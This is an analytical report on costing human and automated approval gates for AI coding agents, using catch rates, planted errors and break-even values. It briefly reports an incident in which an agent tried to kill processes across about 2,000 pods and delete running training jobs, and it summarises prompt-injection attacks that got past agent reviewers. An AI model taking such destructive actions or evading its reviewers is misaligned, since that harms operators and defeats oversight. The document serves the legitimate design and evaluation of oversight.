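Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they look good makes a false positive more likely. A company that tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of finding a difference between two identical arrangements. It should fix the number of batches in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. It can still stop early if the experiment is causing harm.

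Choosing the severity cut-off after seeing the results can change the catch rate just as much. The reviewer in the worked example caught 80% of harmful requests with a severity of 3 or more, but only 50% of those with a severity of 7 or more. Someone could report whichever figure supported their view on keeping the gate. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by declaring what counted as a loss, and the rule for approving a gate, before they read the results.

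Dropping unanswered requests also distorts the result. Suppose a reviewer refuses 48 of 96 planted errors, approves 32 and never answers the other 16. Leaving out those 16 gives a catch rate of 60%, although the reviewer caught only 50%. If the gate refuses requests that expire unanswered, it stops 67% of the errors, but it also refuses any harmless requests that expire. The company should report both the 50% and the 67%. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), a test of clinical agents, similarly keeps answers that can't be scored in the total and counts them as empty.

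## Writing the price statement

A price statement should let someone who disagrees with it check each figure and recalculate the price under other assumptions. Health economists have faced the same problem, because makers of treatments have an interest in the results of cost and benefit studies. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) sets a common standard for what such a study should report. A company can likewise use a fixed template for the price statements of its gates.

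### Why one percentage isn't enough

Approval rate alone doesn't show how careful a reviewer is, because a reviewer can approve almost everything and still catch most harmful actions. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, according to Trębacz and colleagues, but it missed only about a tenth of the harmful actions in OpenAI's own test. People who use Claude Code approve slightly less, at 97%, yet the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. The two tests used different actions, so their results aren't directly comparable.

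A high refusal rate can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues tested an automated approver called TS-Guard, which blocked 38.9% of the commands in one set of tasks and at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks. But it blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 8.8% of the safe versions, so it was no more likely to stop a harmful command than a harmless copy of it.

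Approval rates also leave out actions that never produced a prompt. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules stopped 97 of 245 unwanted actions, or 40%. Their rules blocked 31 and let 15 run without a prompt, and they approved 133 of the 199 that reached them as prompts. Counting only the prompts would put the share stopped at a third.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, includes both kinds of error, but it depends on how many of the requests are harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared two approval screens that contained the same facts, a chronological log and a screen designed around the consequences of approving. Half of the requests were harmful, and people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the consequence screen and 77.5% with the log. If only 2% had been harmful, as in the worked example, the same error rates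 would result in 85.6% accuracy with the consequence screen and 87.1% with the log, while someone who approved everything without reading it would score 98%.

The paper avoids this problem by also reporting each error rate with its own interval. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the log, an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). They approved 103 of 120 harmless requests with the screen and 105 of 120 with the log, an adjusted difference of 1.7 points (95% interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more). Because the second interval is so wide, the paper does not claim that the screen keeps harmless approvals within five points of the log.

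### The template

One batch contains too few harmful requests to give a reliable price, so the company in the worked example runs ten batches in each arm and plants 96 errors across the gated batches. The reviewer stops 48 of them. Of the 3,000 real requests, 60 are labelled harmful, which is still six per batch. The reviewer wrongly refuses 29 of the 2,940 harmless requests, or about three per batch. All figures below exclude time spent on planted errors.

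| Entry | What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | What each arrangement holds for approval | Every action that affects anything outside the workspace, against no gate |
| Batch | Tasks, agents, reviewers and repetitions | Ten batches of 200 tasks, ten agents, one reviewer |
| Throughput | Tasks correctly finished per hour in both arms | 30 without the gate, 20.6 with it |
| Response time | Median and 95th percentile | 5.4 and 10.2 minutes |
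| Reviewer time | Hours per batch | 5 |
| Harmful actions stopped | Number per batch at each level of severity | 0.9 of 2 at severity 7 or more, 2.1 of 4 below |
| Wrong refusals | Number, share of harmless requests and tasks lost | 3 per batch, 1%, one task |
| Intervals | A range for every measured result | Catch rate of 40% to 60% |
| Load | Requests per hour and reviewer utilisation | 31 per hour, 52% |
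| Who bears each cost | The team or person behind each number | Finance supplies the reviewer, the product team waits |

The estimates of how many harmful requests the reviewer stops at each severity come from the planted errors. The company planted 32 errors with a severity of 7 or more, and the reviewer stopped 14 of them (44%). The reviewer stopped 34 of the 64 milder ones (53%). At these rates, the reviewer would stop an average of 0.9 of the two severe harmful requests in an average batch and 2.1 of the four milder ones.

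A reader who plans to run 16 agents can't use a response time measured with ten unless the statement gives the load.

The last entry prevents a team from making its gate look less burdensome by shifting the work to another team. In the example, the product team could truthfully report that the gate took none of its staff's time, because the reviewer works in finance. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, warns that a proposal isn't good value if it simply transfers costs from one part of the public sector to another. The gate may also burden customers, for instance by delaying a repair they need.

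People don't always fill in a template they are given. Circular A-4 is the US government's guidance to federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations, but the government's own reports to Congress document substantial noncompliance with it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025). A manager who receives a price statement without a comparator or a count of wrong refusals should send it back.

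### The price in hours

Compared with no gate, the gate in the worked example takes five hours of reviewer time per batch, delays the batch by 180 minutes and produces about three wrong refusals. It stops three of the six harmful actions. For each harmful action stopped, the gate therefore takes 100 minutes of reviewer time, adds 60 minutes of delay and produces about one wrong refusal.

If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the gate would stop an average of 0.82 per batch. Review time and delay would stay the same, so each action stopped would take about 6.1 reviewer hours and 3.7 hours of delay.

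The 180 minutes and the fall in throughput measure the same loss, so a price statement can include both but should count only one in any total.

### The break-even value

To combine hours and wrong refusals into one price, the company has to assign a dollar value to each. Suppose it uses $60 for each reviewer hour, $100 for each hour the batch is delayed, and $20 for an average wrong refusal. The $20 covers retries and the occasional lost task.

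| Cost | Quantity per batch | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | 5 hours | $60 | $300 |
| Delay | 3 hours | $100 | $300 |
| Wrong refusals | 3 | $20 | $60 |
| All costs | | | $660 |

The break-even value is the total cost divided by the number of additional harmful actions stopped:

break-even value = added cost ÷ additional harmful actions stopped

With three actions stopped, the gate pays for itself if those actions would have done more than $220 of damage each, on average. At the testers' catch rate, this break-even value is about $810.

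HM Treasury calls this kind of figure a switching value and recommends it for benefits that are hard to price. The analyst calculates how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then uses past evidence to explain whether it is likely to be that large. This is easier than estimating the damage. A company may not know whether its average incident costs $2,000 or $20,000 but still be confident that it costs more than $220.

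The prices should reflect what the time is worth in its best alternative use, which may differ from what the company pays for it. If the company has spare agents and nobody is waiting for the results, an hour of delay costs almost nothing, and the break-even value falls to $120. If only a specialist whose time is worth $150 an hour can judge the requests, the break-even value rises to $370. A statement that lists the quantities separately lets readers use their own prices.

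The break-even value is also subject to sampling error, because it is estimated from 48 catches among 96 planted errors and 60 harmful requests in ten batches. The gate could plausibly stop an average of 2.2 to 4.1 actions per batch, so the break-even value could be anywhere from about $160 to $300.

The break-even value has to be compared with the average damage, which may depend on one rare disaster. Suppose the four actions stopped in the first batch would have cost $60 to restore a test folder, nothing for the push the server would have rejected, $500 for the duplicate payment and $20,000 for a day of lost orders. The average is $5,140, but without the lost orders, the other three average $187, below the break-even value. HM Treasury cautions that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare outcomes with extreme costs. One remedy is to give a second break-even value for severe actions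 alone. The gate in the example stops about 0.9 of these per batch, so it pays for itself on them alone if each would cost at least $750.

### Comparing several arrangements

The break-even value is a version of a standard measure in health economics, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

ICER = (C₁ − C₀) ÷ (E₁ − E₀)

C₁ and E₁ are the cost and effect of the new treatment, and C₀ and E₀ are those of the alternative. *A Health Opportunity Cost Threshold for Cost Effectiveness Analysis in the US* (2020) defines the alternative as the next best available treatment. For a gate, the effect is the number of harmful actions stopped, and the alternative is the comparator.

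The choice of alternative can change the result greatly. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025) summarises a study that compared newer colorectal cancer screening tests, including two that look for DNA, with a standard stool test. The newer tests cost seven to nine times as much per case detected, but the standard test would have found many of the same cancers. Each additional cancer that either DNA test found early cost more than $700,000, about 30 to 40 times as much as one found by the standard test.

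When there are more than two options, an analyst ranks them by cost and removes any that are dominated. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on treatments, defines an option as dominated if another costs less and does more. It also removes an option if a combination of others would be more cost-effective, which is called extended dominance. Suppose a spot check costs $20 per batch and stops one harmful action, while an automated reviewer costs $26 and stops three. Using the reviewer on only half of the batches would stop an average of 1.5 harmful actions per batch for $13, so the analyst would remove the spot check.

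The table applies this method to the arrangements the company tried on its first batch, using the same prices but leaving out wrong refusals.

| Arrangement | Cost per batch | Harmful actions stopped, of 6 | Cost per additional action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $0 | 0 | |
| Automated review with escalation | $26 | 3 | $9 |
| Risky actions only | $188 | 4 | $162 |
| Every action | $600 | 4 | Dominated |
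| Plans | about $730 | 1 | Dominated |
| Finished output | about $930 | 2 | Dominated |

The gate on every action doesn't meet NICE's definition, which requires an option to be less effective, because it stops as many harmful actions as the gate on risky ones. But it costs three times as much, and analysts usually also remove options that cost more for the same result.

Compared with no gate, the gate on risky actions costs $47 per action stopped. If the alternative is automated review, the relevant price is the $162 for the fourth action stopped.

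Dominance has to hold on every outcome in the statement. Yan's experiment does not show that automated review dominates standing rules. People with standing rules spent longer and stopped fewer unwanted actions than people with automated review. But among the participants recruited before the late addition to the standing-rules group, those with standing rules completed slightly more of the required actions. The difference was 0.7 percentage points (interval from 1.9 fewer to 3.4 more), which may be chance. Anthropic's study also can't show that the testers' review was dominated, because it does not report wrong refusals for either side.

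### A human gate behind an automated reviewer

Suppose the company in the worked example already has an automated reviewer and adds a person to read each request the reviewer allows. The person still reads nearly all of the 300 requests, so the added cost is about $660 per batch. The only added benefit is that the person catches some harmful actions the automated reviewer misses.

In Anthropic's study, six of 1,053 commands were of this kind. At that rate, a batch with six harmful requests would yield an average of 0.034 additional catches, or one in every 29 batches. The break-even value is then about $19,000 per harmful action stopped. Each additional catch takes 146 reviewer hours and adds 88 hours of delay.

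Medicine had an earlier dispute over a similar calculation. Doctors once advocated screening for colon cancer with six successive stool tests. The earlier tests detect most of the cancers, leaving few for the later ones, and one analysis concluded that the sixth test could cost 20,000 times the average per cancer detected. In *The sixth stool guaiac test*, Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed the resulting figure, calling it the "$47 million that never was".

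The $19,000 is also uncertain, because it divides a large cost by only six catches. With a count that small, chance alone makes anything from about two to 13 plausible, so the break-even value could be anywhere from about $9,000 to $53,000. The value also depends on who the reviewer is and which errors the agent makes. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed, but someone who knew the project might stop far more.

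The automated reviewer also misses more harmful actions when the limits of a request are unclear. In Ji and colleagues' test of such requests, it missed 70% of the harmful actions it checked. The table shows how the price changes with these two assumptions.

| Share of harmful actions the automated reviewer misses | Share of those the person stops | Additional catches per batch | Break-even value |
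|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, Anthropic's study | 5%, Anthropic's study | 0.034 | $19,000 |
| 11%, Anthropic's study | 50% | 0.33 | $2,000 |
| 70%, ambiguous requests | 13.6% | 0.57 | $1,150 |
| 70%, ambiguous requests | 50% | 2.1 | $310 |

A company can measure the second column for its own staff by planting harmful requests that its automated reviewer has allowed. Until then, it should report the range in the table, not just the $19,000.

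Even if the $19,000 were exact, it wouldn't show that the gate is a waste of money. A company whose agents can delete its main database might gladly pay that much to stop one deletion, though a company whose agents only edit drafts would not.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is the value of the errors stopped minus the cost. It avoids the problem that ratios have when a gate catches few additional errors. *Net Health Benefits* proposes it for health economics, arguing that confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios are inappropriate in many situations. When there are several options, the best is the one with the highest net benefit. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies* applies this rule to ways of preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements.

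If stopping one harmful action is worth $100, automated review in the worked example has a net benefit of $274 (3 × $100 − $26), and the gate on risky actions has a net benefit of $212. At $500, the gate on risky actions is the better choice, with a net benefit of $1,812 compared with $1,474 for automated review. Their net benefits are equal at $162, the incremental ratio in the earlier table. The gate on every action has a lower net benefit than the gate on risky actions, whatever stopping a harmful action is worth.

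NICE asks for net health benefit at two values, £25,000 and £35,000 for each additional year of life in full health. A company that can't agree on the value of a stopped error could report a gate's net benefit at a low value and a high one. Andrews argues that policymakers may make wrong decisions if they are given a ratio instead of a net benefit when the size of the effect is unclear, as it usually is for harmful actions.

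Net benefit also stays the same whether wrong refusals count as a cost or as a reduction in the benefit. The ratio of benefits to costs changes, so an analyst could choose whichever treatment makes the gate look better. If each stopped action is worth $500, the full gate's three catches are worth $1,500. Dividing by the whole $660 cost gives a ratio of 2.3. Subtracting the $60 for wrong refusals from the benefit gives $1,440 ÷ $600, or 2.4. The net benefit is $840 in both cases. HM Treasury points out the same ambiguity in public spending, where carbon emissions can go on either side of the ratio. It also tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below some threshold, because no single figure covers everything that matters.

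The reviewer could also have used the same hours to prevent harm in another way. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* defines net health benefit as the health gained minus the health given up elsewhere. Suppose the reviewer could have spent the five hours removing permissions that agents don't need, and that this would have prevented two harmful actions per batch. The gate caught three, so its net benefit would be one harmful action prevented per batch.

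### A specimen statement

For the gate in the worked example, a complete statement could read as follows.

> Over ten batches of 200 tasks, the company compared having no gate with requiring approval for every agent action that reaches outside the workspace. Figures are per batch, with 95% intervals in brackets. The gate lowered throughput from 30 to 20.6 correctly finished tasks an hour and added 180 minutes (171 to 189). At 31 requests an hour, the median response time was 5.4 minutes and the 95th percentile was 10.2 minutes. One reviewer from finance spent 5 hours, and the product team bore the delay. The reviewer stopped 48 of 96 planted errors (40% to 60%), including 14 of the 32 most severe (28% to 61%). This implies that the gate would stop 3 of 6 real harmful actions (2.2 to 4.1). The reviewer wrongly refused 3 harmless requests (2 to 4), which lost one task. At $60 per reviewer hour,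 $100 per hour of delay and $20 per wrong refusal, the gate costs $660. It breaks even if the harmful actions it stops would have cost an average of $220 each ($160 to $300).

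## What the price leaves out

The specimen statement's break-even value of $220 comes from 60 harmful requests, none of which would have ruined the company. Someone who wants to keep the gate at a higher price could argue that it guards against disasters too rare to appear in ten batches, that the law requires it, or that it keeps people responsible and skilled. An argument for removing it could be that the agents have changed since the company measured the gate.

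### Disasters missing from the sample

Suppose the agents in the worked example could, very rarely, ask to delete the company's main database and its backups, which would cost $5 million. The company found no such request among the 3,000 it labelled. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 requests, or about one every three batches. That rate is implausibly high, but the company can't use the data to choose among lower ones.

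The company can instead assume a probability openly and show how much depends on it. Suppose the ordinary errors that the gate stops would cost an average of only $100 each. The three it stops per batch are then worth $300, which is $360 less than the gate costs. The reviewer stopped 44% of the most severe planted errors. If the same share applies to disasters, the gate's added value per batch is

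value of disasters prevented = chance per batch × 0.44 × $5,000,000

| Assumed chance of a disastrous request | Value of disasters prevented, per batch | Net benefit of the gate, per batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$360 |
| 1 in 100,000 batches | $22 | −$338 |
| 1 in 10,000 batches | $220 | −$140 |
| 1 in 1,000 batches | $2,200 | $1,840 |

The gate breaks even if about one in 6,100 batches contains a disastrous request. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 18,000 batches without such a request, or 70 years at one batch per working day. Supporters of the gate can therefore assume a rate of one in 1,000 and opponents one in 100,000, and no experiment will settle which is right. The price statement should give the one in 6,100 threshold so that readers can judge whether disastrous requests are at least that common.

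Near misses offer some evidence of how likely a disaster is. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which some cloud software runs. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. A company that logs such cases can combine their frequency with the chance that its other safeguards would fail. If an agent asks to delete the database once in 500 batches and the backups would fail one time in 20, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 per batch, too low to justify the gate. If the backups would fail one time in ten, the chance is one in 5,000, high enough to justify it. The company can test its backups, which is much easier than waiting for disasters. It should also check whether an agent that can delete the database can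 delete the backups too, because then the two failures would tend to happen together.

Even a very large potential loss doesn't justify every gate. Suppose an automated reviewer already checks commands, and adding a human reviewer stops only another 0.57% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's test. Counting only the disasters it prevents, the $660 gate would pay for itself only if a disastrous request came up at least once every 43 batches. If the company's own staff would stop half of what the automated reviewer misses, one disastrous request in about 420 batches would be enough.

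These calculations use average losses, which understate the problem if a single disaster would bankrupt the company. Such a company might reasonably pay more than the average loss for protection, as people do when they buy insurance. But it should first look for something cheaper than a gate. Claude Code's automated reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders. To do one of these, a user has to turn off automated review or run the command personally. A similar ban on deleting backups would take no reviewer time.

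### Gates that the law requires

A company can't remove a gate that the law requires, whatever it costs. In the European Union, the main rule on human oversight of AI, Article 14 of the AI Act, covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are mainly AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI for listed purposes such as screening job applicants (Annex III). An agent that fixes bugs in a company's own software would usually fall outside both groups.

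The European Commission's *Article 14*, as most recently amended, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, and override it or stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much.

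The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

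None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it lets the Commission limit how far the article applies to products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

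Systems that reach the market before these dates have a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. Removing an approval step might count as a significant change, so a provider should get legal advice before counting the removal as a saving.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Companies also have little official guidance on what effective oversight requires in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

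If the law requires human oversight, the company should compare its gate with the cheapest arrangement that complies, rather than with having no gate. In the worked example, a gate on risky actions costs $188 per batch and a gate on every action costs $600. If the gate on risky actions would satisfy the law, going beyond the law costs $412 per batch. Measuring the catch rate is still worthwhile. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but a company whose reviewers approve most planted errors would find it hard to argue that they oversee the system effectively.

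### Responsibility for a bad approval

A gate leaves a record of who allowed each action, which a manager may value even if the gate catches little. But the record can also lead people to blame someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they understand it, can see what it does, have control over it and have the chance to intervene in time.

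In the worked example, the finance reviewer approved sending a customer list to the wrong supplier. If the prompt showed only a file name and an address, the reviewer could not have known the supplier was wrong. The approval would then show whom to blame but not who could have prevented the mistake. Passi and Singh recommend giving people oversight duties only if they also have the time, training, authority and expertise to carry them out. A price statement that counts accountability as a benefit should therefore report what the reviewer could see and whether they were free to refuse.

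A company can also assign responsibility without making agents wait, by naming an owner for each agent and logging the owner's instructions and the agent's actions. A gate adds the chance to refuse an action before it happens, but the catch rate already measures how much that chance is worth.

### Reviewers' skills

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an agent's requests tends to leave people less able, rather than more, to understand how it behaves and step in when it fails, because long use of automated systems weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. They build on a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who observed that operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they are most needed.

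Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. Neither finding shows how the skill of people who approve agents' actions changes over time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on overseeing AI generally, most of which either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

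A company can estimate a gate's value as training by pricing another way to get the same training. At 20 batches a month, the gate in the worked example takes 100 reviewer hours, or $6,000. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI. Two hours of exercises a month would cost $120. The gate might teach things that the exercises don't, such as how these particular agents behave, but a supporter of the gate would have to show that this is worth the extra $5,880 a month.

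### Redesigning review or automating it

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design oversight around the limits of human attention. For instance, reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval. Agents could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and keep people from approving work they benefit from.

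Such changes would also take reviewer time. If the reviewer spent 30 seconds answering a question for every request in the worked example, review would take another 150 minutes per batch, and throughput would fall from about 21 tasks an hour to 19. Asking only about the 100 risky requests would add 50 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

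Anthropic also starts from the problem that people approve prompts by habit, but concludes that an automated reviewer should handle the routine ones. Companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), and people could not approve each action individually, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic also has stronger evidence, since its automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, while Mitchell and colleagues report no test of their redesign. But the testers saw ordinary approval prompts, so the study doesn't show how automated review compares with a well-designed human gate.

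The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks for anything that needs no judgment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The main open question is whether someone who no longer sees routine requests can judge the rare serious ones. Under automated review in the worked example, a person who sees only 12 requests per batch will be less tired than someone who reads 300, but will know less about what the agents normally do. To test which matters more, a company could show half of its reviewers only the escalated requests and have the other half also read a sample of routine ones. It could then plant errors among the escalated requests and compare how many each group catches.

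Careless approvals might also make later agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward plans that are easy to skim. They have not measured this effect, and an experiment with a fixed model can't detect it.

### When a price expires

A price applies to the model, tools, workload and reviewers that the company measured. Some comparisons go out of date before publication. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents for Anthropic with attacks that hid instructions in material the agents read. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's Codex with its automated reviewer, and never against Claude Code with its own reviewer. Anthropic published the results on 7 August and noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before,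 which could change the results.

An update can also introduce new mistakes. Anthropic strengthened its reviewer after Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that got past it. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Gates can also narrow without anyone deciding to narrow them. In June 2026, the share of Claude Code users with rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company that measured its gate in the spring might have had a much narrower one by autumn.

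| Change | What it may alter | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the agents | Speed, number of requests, kinds of error | Throughput in both arms, share of harmful requests, catch rate |
| New tools or permissions | Worst possible damage, actions that the policy misses | Coverage of the policy in shadow mode, catch rate for the new actions |
| Heavier load | Waiting time, care taken by reviewers | Response time, catch rate at busy hours |
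| New reviewers | Reading time, both kinds of reviewer error | Catch rate and wrong refusals for each person |
| New automated reviewer | The comparator | Its decisions on saved requests |

Most of these checks take much less work than the original experiment. The event log already contains response times, and software can replay saved requests to an automated reviewer in minutes. For new models, a company can rerun a fixed set of tasks across agents and versions, as the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied does. Running 50 tasks in a sandbox without a gate would show whether a new model makes more requests or different mistakes. If it does, the company should repeat the full comparison.

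Reviewers can become careless even when nothing else has changed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the company measures. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave each request open longer. The company should therefore use these signs to decide when to plant errors, and keep the signs out of performance reviews. If reviewers miss the planted errors, the company can give them a break, different work or more training.

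### Setting the decision rule in advance

Before it repeats a measurement, the company should write down which results would lead it to narrow, widen or remove the gate, as it listed its outcomes before the first run.

Suppose the company in the worked example agrees that stopping a harmful action is worth $500. Reviewing the 200 less risky requests in each batch costs $412, excluding wrong refusals, so reviewers would have to catch about eight harmful actions among these requests in ten batches to justify the cost. The rule also needs a margin for chance. If catches are independent, two or fewer in ten batches would put the whole 95% interval below eight, and the company could narrow the gate. Fifteen or more would put the whole interval above eight, and the company could keep the gate as it is. For any number in between, the company could run ten more batches, using stricter limits because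 it would be testing the results a second time. It could also decide now which arrangement to keep if the result is still unclear after that.

Removing a gate calls for more evidence, because harmful actions may go unnoticed once nobody reviews them. The company could require that the lowest plausible break-even value exceed $500, that no law require the gate, and that the assumed chance of disaster be too low to justify keeping it. If the company's staff did no better than Anthropic's testers, a human gate behind an automated reviewer would easily meet the first condition, because its lowest plausible break-even value would be about $9,000.

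If even one action outside the gate causes or nearly causes harm of severity 7 or more, the company can start requiring approval for that type of action immediately, since waiting for a statistically significant result would mean waiting for more damage. After a few years, these additions might make the gate cover almost everything, so each one should lapse after three months unless tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch enough harmful actions of that type to justify the cost.
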